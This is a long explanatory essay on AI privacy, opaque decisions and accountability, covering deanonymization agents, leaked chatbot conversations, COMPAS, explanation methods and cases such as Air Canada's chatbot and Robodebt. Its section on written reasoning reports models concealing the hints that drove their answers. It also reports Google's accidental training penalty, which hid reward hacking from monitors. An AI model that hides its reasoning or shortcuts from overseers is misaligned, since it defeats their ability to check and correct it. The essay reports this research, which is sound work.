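In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. But people had produced the reference answers by reading the comments, so the test partly measured whether the model agreed with those people.

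AI can also be used to identify who wrote anonymous posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that summarises someone's posts, searches the web for people who fit, and checks whether the details match. They tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles had linked to their real names on LinkedIn, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

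In another experiment, the researchers used a language model to match Hacker News accounts to a large set of LinkedIn profiles. They set the system to name someone only when it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right. It found 45.1% of the matches, while an older method without a language model found 0.1%.

These users were easier to identify than most because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to stay anonymous. A test on people who had been promised some anonymity is more worrying. Anthropic had published interviews with scientists after redacting some details, and Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that the agent identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, though they couldn't fully verify this.

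Researchers knew long before language models that a few details can identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. A skilled investigator could also have traced many of the Hacker News users by hand, but an AI agent makes the search much cheaper. If a government wanted to unmask 10,000 anonymous critics, the search would cost $40,000 at $4 each, whereas nobody would have paid investigators to try all 10,000. If the agent did as well as it did on Hacker News, it would name about 6,700 of the critics correctly and blame about 740 people for posts they hadn't written. It would probably do worse on critics who were careful.

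Language models may also help people stay anonymous. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that recognises who wrote a news article from its style, then used the agent's reasoning to guide a rewrite. The rewritten articles were harder to trace and kept their meaning. But rewriting only disguises style, so people whose posts mention their employer, their home town and their dog's rare illness would also need to leave those details out.

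### Exposed conversations

People tell chatbots things they would once have told only a doctor or kept to themselves, and the company running the chatbot usually keeps a record. On March 20, 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the fault might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

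In the summer of 2025, chatbot conversations leaked because of how sharing features were designed. ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box that let search engines find it. Reporters found thousands of these chats through Google, including some about mental health, and OpenAI removed the option. That August, Forbes reported that search engines had also listed more than 370,000 shared Grok conversations, though Grok users had been given no such choice.

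Courts can expose chats too. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted to check whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The result with the scientists' interviews is a reason to doubt that removing these details is enough to keep users anonymous, although confidentiality rules bind the lawyers who read the chats.

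The sale of Character.AI is the largest transfer of users' conversations so far. The company ran chatbots that played characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and put its assets up for sale. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with location data and risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

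If a company's privacy policy forbids the sale of personal data, American bankruptcy law allows the sale only if the buyer honours the policy, or if the court appoints a privacy ombudsman and approves the sale. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued its policy already allowed the transfer. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one.

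In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered the day before. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal's promises about users' privacy would end once the sale closed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale.

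The terms then improved somewhat. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of December 2, reported a winning bid of over $32 million from Smirks and Pangs. The company also promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. It isn't clear whether the promise covers chats that a user who is now 19 wrote at 16, though the attorneys general had asked for protection for anything written by a minor. Some children will also have lied about their age, so their accounts could still be transferred.

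Character.AI says this isn't a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the same service and users will keep their chat histories. That is a fair point on Nissenbaum's account, since the change of owner matters less if the chats stay inside the service and are used for the same purpose. It would matter a great deal if the new owner used someone's confessions to a chatbot therapist to target advertising, so it is important whether the court's order limits what the owner can do.

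### How much of this is new

One objection to AI privacy rules is that most leaks are ordinary security or business failures. The leaks of AI conversations largely support this, since a fault in how a website stores data, a badly designed sharing button and a court order could all have affected an email provider. Even the Character.AI sale has a precedent in 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers and was sold to a nonprofit led by its co-founder for $305 million. Rules for such cases should cover any company that holds intimate records, whether or not it uses AI.

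AI changes what personal information can be leaked. Many people tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that few of them would have typed into a search engine. AI agents can also cause security failures, as when one took information from Australia's Medicare portal.

The objection is weakest against inference. An agent can unmask an anonymous writer without any company losing data, so better security wouldn't help. Inference is also where AI most clearly adds to the harm, because Lermen and colleagues compared their agent with an older method on the same task. That AI adds to the harm is the second of the five claims that a case for a guardrail needs.

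### Whether extraction hurts anyone

Another objection is that a researcher who extracts text in a laboratory hasn't harmed anybody. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of undisclosed data in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages over the false label. It found that the label hadn't harmed the rest, because it had stayed in the bureau's files.

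For memorised personal data, this objection is mostly right so far. The strongest extraction results concern novels. If a model reproduces most of a novel, the author may have a copyright claim, but that is a separate matter from privacy. The best controlled study of contact details found almost nothing, and there is no good count of people harmed by the memorisation of their personal data.

But someone who uses a model to find an ex-partner's address won't publish the result, and the ex-partner may never learn how it happened. So the absence of known victims is weaker evidence that no one was harmed than it would be for car crashes. Laboratory work can also give developers time to act. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results 90 days before publishing, though their method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

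Known cases, such as Reid's arrest and the chats that strangers could read on Google, show that the other routes cause harm, but nobody has measured how often.

### What the fines have established

In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for starting to train its chatbot on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. The case was supposed to settle whether developers may do this. The Garante also found that OpenAI told users too little, failed to check their ages and didn't report the March 2023 fault to the authority.

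On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled that fine because the Garante had lost the power to impose it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a base in one member country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have sent the unfinished case to Ireland.

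The trade news site PPC Land (2026) explains that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law professor Theodore Christakis called the Garante's underlying findings hard to contest (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). He and the lawyer Giulio Monga later argued that the ruling might leave nobody able to judge what OpenAI did before February 2024, because the court took the case away from Italy without deciding that Ireland could cover that period. As of June, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

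Regulators have reached firmer findings in other cases, with uneven results. Italy fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI's owner €158,000, partly over weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. In the Canadian case, the regulators said OpenAI had since taken steps that better protect personal information.

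Privacy law has been harder to enforce against Clearview. Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but it has no office in the EU and disputes that European rules apply to it. In Illinois, which requires consent for collecting face data, people filed a class action against the company. Under a settlement approved in 2025, they get a 23% stake in Clearview instead of cash, so they receive more if its database becomes more valuable.

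The announced totals for GDPR fines overstate what regulators have achieved. PPC Land (2026) puts fines since 2018 at €7.1 billion, but courts have annulled or companies are contesting about €2.8 billion of that. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of the rest may have ended in a correction, which can help the person who complained more than a fine would.

Laws cover most of these privacy harms but often fail to correct them. The main exception is inference from someone's public posts, where it is much less clear that the law gives that person a usable remedy. GDPR treats a deduction about an identifiable person as personal data, but that person can't challenge it, or use any right they may have to an explanation, unless they know about it.

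There is less evidence on whether new guardrails would reduce the harm and be worth their drawbacks, which for privacy law include its effects on smaller firms. Judging from VaultGemma, strongly limiting memorisation sets a model's performance back by roughly five years of progress. Deleting old conversations sacrifices much less, and Character.AI couldn't have sold chats it had already deleted, though many of its users wanted to keep them.

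## Opaque decisions: what can and cannot be explained

People can't challenge a decision effectively if nobody can tell them how it came about. A decision is opaque when those affected by it, or those overseeing it, can't find out how a person or system reached it.

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep its method secret. The method may be open, but the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or the system may be so large and complex that even experts can't follow it.

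Each form of opacity needs a different remedy. If a lender refuses to show a rejected borrower its formula, a court can order it to. If the formula is 40 pages of code, the borrower also needs an expert or a plain summary. If it is a neural network with billions of weights, even an expert can't read it, so the lender would have to use a simpler model, or someone would have to test the complex one from outside. Because people call all of these systems "black boxes", they sometimes propose years of research for a problem that a court order could solve.

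### Eric Loomis and the secret score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison.

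Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know which population the software had compared Loomis with. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

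But the court limited how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Reports that include the scores must carry warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised questions about racial disparities, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to the encyclopedia entry *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

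Letting defendants check their answers protects them against clerical errors but not against a bad formula. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to juvenile arrests, Loomis could have confirmed every answer without discovering the problem. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. The court could have ordered Northpointe to show the formula to the defence's expert in confidence.

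### Models simple enough to read

Based on COMPAS's documentation, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the model may be simple enough that people could understand it if Northpointe published it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that decisions with serious consequences should use models that people can read in full.

Her main example is a model trained on the Broward County data that ProPublica had used. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are

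- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Staff are also more likely to make mistakes on long forms. If they enter each of 130 answers with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

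An algorithm found these rules by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin says readable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones for well-organised records with meaningful columns, such as ages and past convictions, although many developers assume that readability reduces accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly.

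In a well-known reply in 2020, Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain itself, and a human surgeon who cures 80% and can explain their decisions. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Most patients would presumably want it to be available.

Rudin's proposal wouldn't ban it, however. She suggests forbidding a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. The main disagreement is about how often a readable model can match a black box. Rudin has good evidence that it can when the data are criminal records or credit histories. She thinks developers can also build some readability into image models, but nobody has built a system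 that can hold a conversation using only a short list of rules.

Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is also a low standard, since COMPAS was wrong about a third of the time in ProPublica's data. A readable model can still be unfair. Rudin's example treats a 19-year-old man differently from a 19-year-old woman with the same record, though anyone who reads the model can see this and object.

### Explanations produced afterwards

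Many developers keep the complex model and add a simpler one that imitates its outputs. They then present this simpler model as an explanation. For instance, this simpler model might show that people who are behind on their debts tend to get rejected.

Rudin points out that the imitation can't be perfect, or there would be no need for the original. If it matches the original on 90% of decisions, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell whether their decision is among them.

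An imitation can match the original model's outputs but reach them in a different way. A model that uses only age and criminal history may produce results that correlate with race. The imitation could then reproduce those results by using race, which would wrongly suggest that the original had flagged someone for being black. Rudin accuses ProPublica of a similar mistake in its statistical analysis of COMPAS. That criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's main finding, because its reporters counted the incorrect flags for each group directly.

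An explanation can also hide discrimination. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but gave unbiased outputs when two popular explanation methods tested them, so the explanations pointed to harmless factors. A company could use the same technique to conceal a biased model.

These methods are still useful for finding faults. John Zech's X-ray networks, which did worse at unfamiliar hospitals, had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. Rudin accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this. But a rejected borrower, unlike an engineer, usually can't test such an explanation.

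### A model's own written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The model generates these steps the same way it generates any other text, so they may not describe what actually produced the answer, even though they look like an ideal explanation in plain language. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers call written reasoning faithful if it does describe what produced the answer.

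In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

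Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. All the hints pointed to wrong answers.

| Hint | Times the answer switched | Share of reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
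| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young thinks this is probably because the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous and the company may have updated the model. Judging the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. With that much variation, we can't judge how faithful a model is from a single percentage.

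The lowest figure in the table may also be too low. Young counted every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, but some answers might have changed anyway, and the reasoning in those cases would not be expected to mention the hint. Each hint appeared in 5,976 tests, so if 3% of answers would have switched by chance, that is about 180 cases, more than a quarter of the 650 in the first row but only about 6% of those in the last.

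Users often see only the final answer, so they can learn much less than an overseer who reads the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found that models can argue for the same answer to two questions even when giving that answer to both is a logical contradiction. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

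### Google's accidental penalty

Developers could make this problem worse by penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, known as reward hacking, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

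Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen far less talk of cheating and might have concluded that the training was working.

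In a comparable run, after Google stopped the reasoning from affecting the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

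A model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. Overseers would then have less reasoning to read, even if the written part were faithful.

### Looking inside the model

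Researchers can also study the activity inside a network. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features computed the approximate size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

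The example shows that a model can be wrong about how it does even simple arithmetic. However, the team said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, and the method captured only part of what the model was doing.

Changing a model's internal activity and observing the result, as Nadaf did with emergent misalignment in 2026, gives much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation does. These methods can test for a mechanism researchers already suspect, but they can't yet completely explain to a loan applicant why a large model rejected her.

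### What European law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to avoid providing this information.

The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything.

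The other judgment came in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the explanation of the decision must let her "understand and challenge" it.

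The agency therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it applied, so she can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the agency claims the information includes a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which will weigh the competing interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that she has a right to an explanation, but not to the algorithm itself.

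The Austrian customer is better off than Loomis was, because a judge can examine what the agency claims is a trade secret and the agency has to explain itself in language she can follow. The ruling helps less with complex systems, because a company can't accurately describe a process that its own staff don't understand, and may be tempted to offer an after-the-fact explanation instead. Rudin warned in 2018 that the GDPR didn't clearly require explanations to be accurate or complete. The Court's focus on what the company actually did partly addresses this concern, but someone still has to check that the explanation matches what the company did.

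Telling an applicant that she would have qualified with €1,000 less debt gives her something to aim for. But another applicant might need to change something else entirely, so the explanation provides little evidence about whether the model treats people consistently.

The GDPR right also doesn't cover decisions over which a person has real influence, such as when a recruiter reads an AI summary and then decides for themselves. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with the help of high-risk systems.

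### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even an accurate explanation might not help anyone. In an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI, but their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Some also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, which could have alerted them to the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance.

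Readable models don't reliably solve this either. In a study published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see the model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On difficult mazes, explanations that were easy to verify made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. An AI tool that points to the relevant clause in a contract helps a lawyer in the same way, since reading one clause is quicker than reading 80 pages. With a heat map on an X-ray, a doctor still has to do all the work of making the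 diagnosis.

These experiments test whether a professional can catch an error. A rejected applicant has different needs and knows things a professional doesn't, for example, that she paid off the debt on her record years ago.

### Whether AI is held to a double standard

Human decisions are opaque too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, so their explanations would have scored zero on the hint tests used with language models.

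John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold AI to a double standard. We accept the reasons a judge gives without examining what happened in the judge's brain, even though the judge may have made those reasons up afterwards. In Loomis's case, the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS scores, and nobody can check whether that is true. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that decisions about treatment and supervision have often depended on a judge's intuition.

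The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. Similarly, a hospital could rely on an opaque diagnostic model that had done well in good trials. This reasoning applies less well to Loomis, because he wanted to know whether the system was right about him, and a trial shows only how often a system is right.

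The double standard objection is persuasive against a demand for a complete account of an AI system's internal workings, but much weaker against a demand to end secrecy, because courts already make that demand of people. In Gardner v. Florida (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that relied partly on a confidential report the defence had never seen. Wisconsin's judges must also explain their sentences, and a higher court can overturn a sentence if the judge didn't explain the reasoning. These rules don't guarantee that a judge's stated reasons are the real ones, but they give the defendant something specific to dispute.

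Courts use software on a large scale, which is one reason to ask more of it than of a single judge. Software is also easier to hold to a high standard. An auditor can run the same application through a lender's model a thousand times, changing only the applicant's sex or postal code, and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who would remember the first application. The test works even on a model that no expert can interpret, but the lender has to give the auditor access to it.

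## Accountability: who answers when an AI system causes harm

An explanation is only one part of accountability. For example, a lender can fully explain why it refused someone a loan and still have no duty to listen to her reply.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum that judges that conduct, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a boss. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can include bad publicity. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information.

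The definition is deliberately narrow because "accountable" is also used as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company can sincerely call itself accountable in the first sense even when nobody has the power to question it.

Accountability also differs from responsibility, liability and transparency. An engineer who knowingly releases a faulty model is morally responsible for the results even if nobody asks her about them. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and an insurer can pay a victim without anyone explaining what happened.

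An AI system can be transparent even if nobody is accountable for its mistakes. Suppose a city uses a model to decide who gets public housing, and publishes the model's code, training data and error rates. A woman works out that the model has misread her income. The housing office tells her that staff must follow the score. The company that built the model says its contract is with the city, and no court or ombudsman will hear her complaint.

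### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. He began with ordinary products. If you use a candle normally and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions, written or simply understood, tell the user what the product will do and so transfer control of it from the maker to the user. Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement:

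1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could know the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning machine forms its own rules from experience, so its maker can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The user can't either, especially if the machine works too fast or too far away for anyone to supervise.
4. So neither of them is responsible when the machine does harm.
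5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of his examples is a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The programmers never told it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

The second premise is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. Developers usually freeze a chatbot's weights before release, so they can test the version the public will get, though not exhaustively.

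A bigger difficulty is what someone has to foresee to be answerable for a harm. Suppose a hospital buys a cancer detector that wrongly alarms 1% of healthy patients, and runs it on 50,000 of them. The hospital can't say which patients will get a false alarm, but it knows there will be about 500, and it has chosen to accept them. Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it, arguing that a statistic doesn't establish who is responsible for a particular error. But we don't excuse a drunk driver for not knowing which pedestrian he would hit. If you knowingly expose people to a risk, you can fairly be asked to justify it. If the hospital has a good justification, such as having no pathologist, it is answerable but not to blame.

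This reply is weaker when nobody knew that kind of harm was possible. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on sloppy code in 2023 had no reason to think this might make it praise Nazis. Nobody seems to be to blame in such a case, but that can happen without AI. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. Learning machines may make such cases more common.

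Another objection is that the law already holds people liable without fault. An employer generally has to pay for harm its staff negligently cause in the course of their work, although it can't predict or control everything they do. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. His first premise is convincing about blame and punishment but much less so about compensation, because a company that profits from a risk can fairly bear its cost and can buy insurance.

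### Many hands and the nearest human

Even when several people could have foreseen a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them accountable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* connects the problem to the way modern work is divided among many people and machines, which makes it hard to trace a harm to any one of them.

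Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a diabetic to take the wrong dose of insulin. One company supplied inaccurate medical text, another trained the model on it, the pharmacy wrote poor instructions for the chatbot, and a contractor turned off a filter. Each can truthfully say that the harm wouldn't have happened without the others. Courts in many countries can order any one of them to pay the full amount and let it recover shares from the rest, which compensates the patient, though she may never learn what happened.

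Blame may instead fall on the person closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the human operator of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control.

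In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road. But it also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising operators weakly, and failing to deal with people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was in control, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

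Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

The criminal cases fit Elish's account well, although Uber also faced consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona and later sold its self-driving business. Vasquez bore some responsibility too, since watching the road was her job. But people are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene, and Uber chose to rely on one person doing it alone.

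### Air Canada's chatbot

Blaming the software is another way to avoid responsibility. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the site explained that the airline didn't give refunds after travel.

Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website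 and could not reasonably expect customers to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable without learning how the chatbot worked, which the airline did not explain. It needed only the chatbot's words, which Moffatt had saved in a screenshot, and the airline's actual policy. So accountability doesn't always require transparency. If a business uses software to speak to customers on its behalf, the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation can be enough.

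This was a small tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. Accountability is also limited when losses are this low, because few customers may bring a claim even if the law is clear enough. If a chatbot misled 1,000 customers in the same way and 1% of them claimed successfully, the airline would pay about C$8,000, while the customers together would have lost about C$650,000.

### Robodebt

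Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, and its main step was simple arithmetic. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year, then compared the result with the income that person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost his job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. His income for the year was A$26,000, so the scheme treated him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when he earned nothing. It then demanded repayment unless he could produce old payslips to prove otherwise.

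The government sent such demands to hundreds of thousands of people from 2015 onwards. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income this way didn't comply with the law. From 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled repeatedly that the government couldn't establish debts by this method. The government kept using it and didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding public ruling. It stopped using averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

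Robodebt is evidence against the view that learning systems are the source of the accountability problem. Officials could foresee the errors and control the formula, and a tribunal had told them the formula was unlawful. But Carney's rulings decided only the cases before him, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so other people who received debt demands couldn't easily cite them.

A royal commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, finally got a full account in 2023. The next year the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. It couldn't punish two of them, both former heads of department, because they had already left. The government did refund the victims' money, and it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025. Taxpayers, including the people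 who had received the demands, bore that cost.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The courts are now dealing with much harder cases, in which families say that a chatbot contributed to a death.

| Case | Main allegation | Position in December 2026 |
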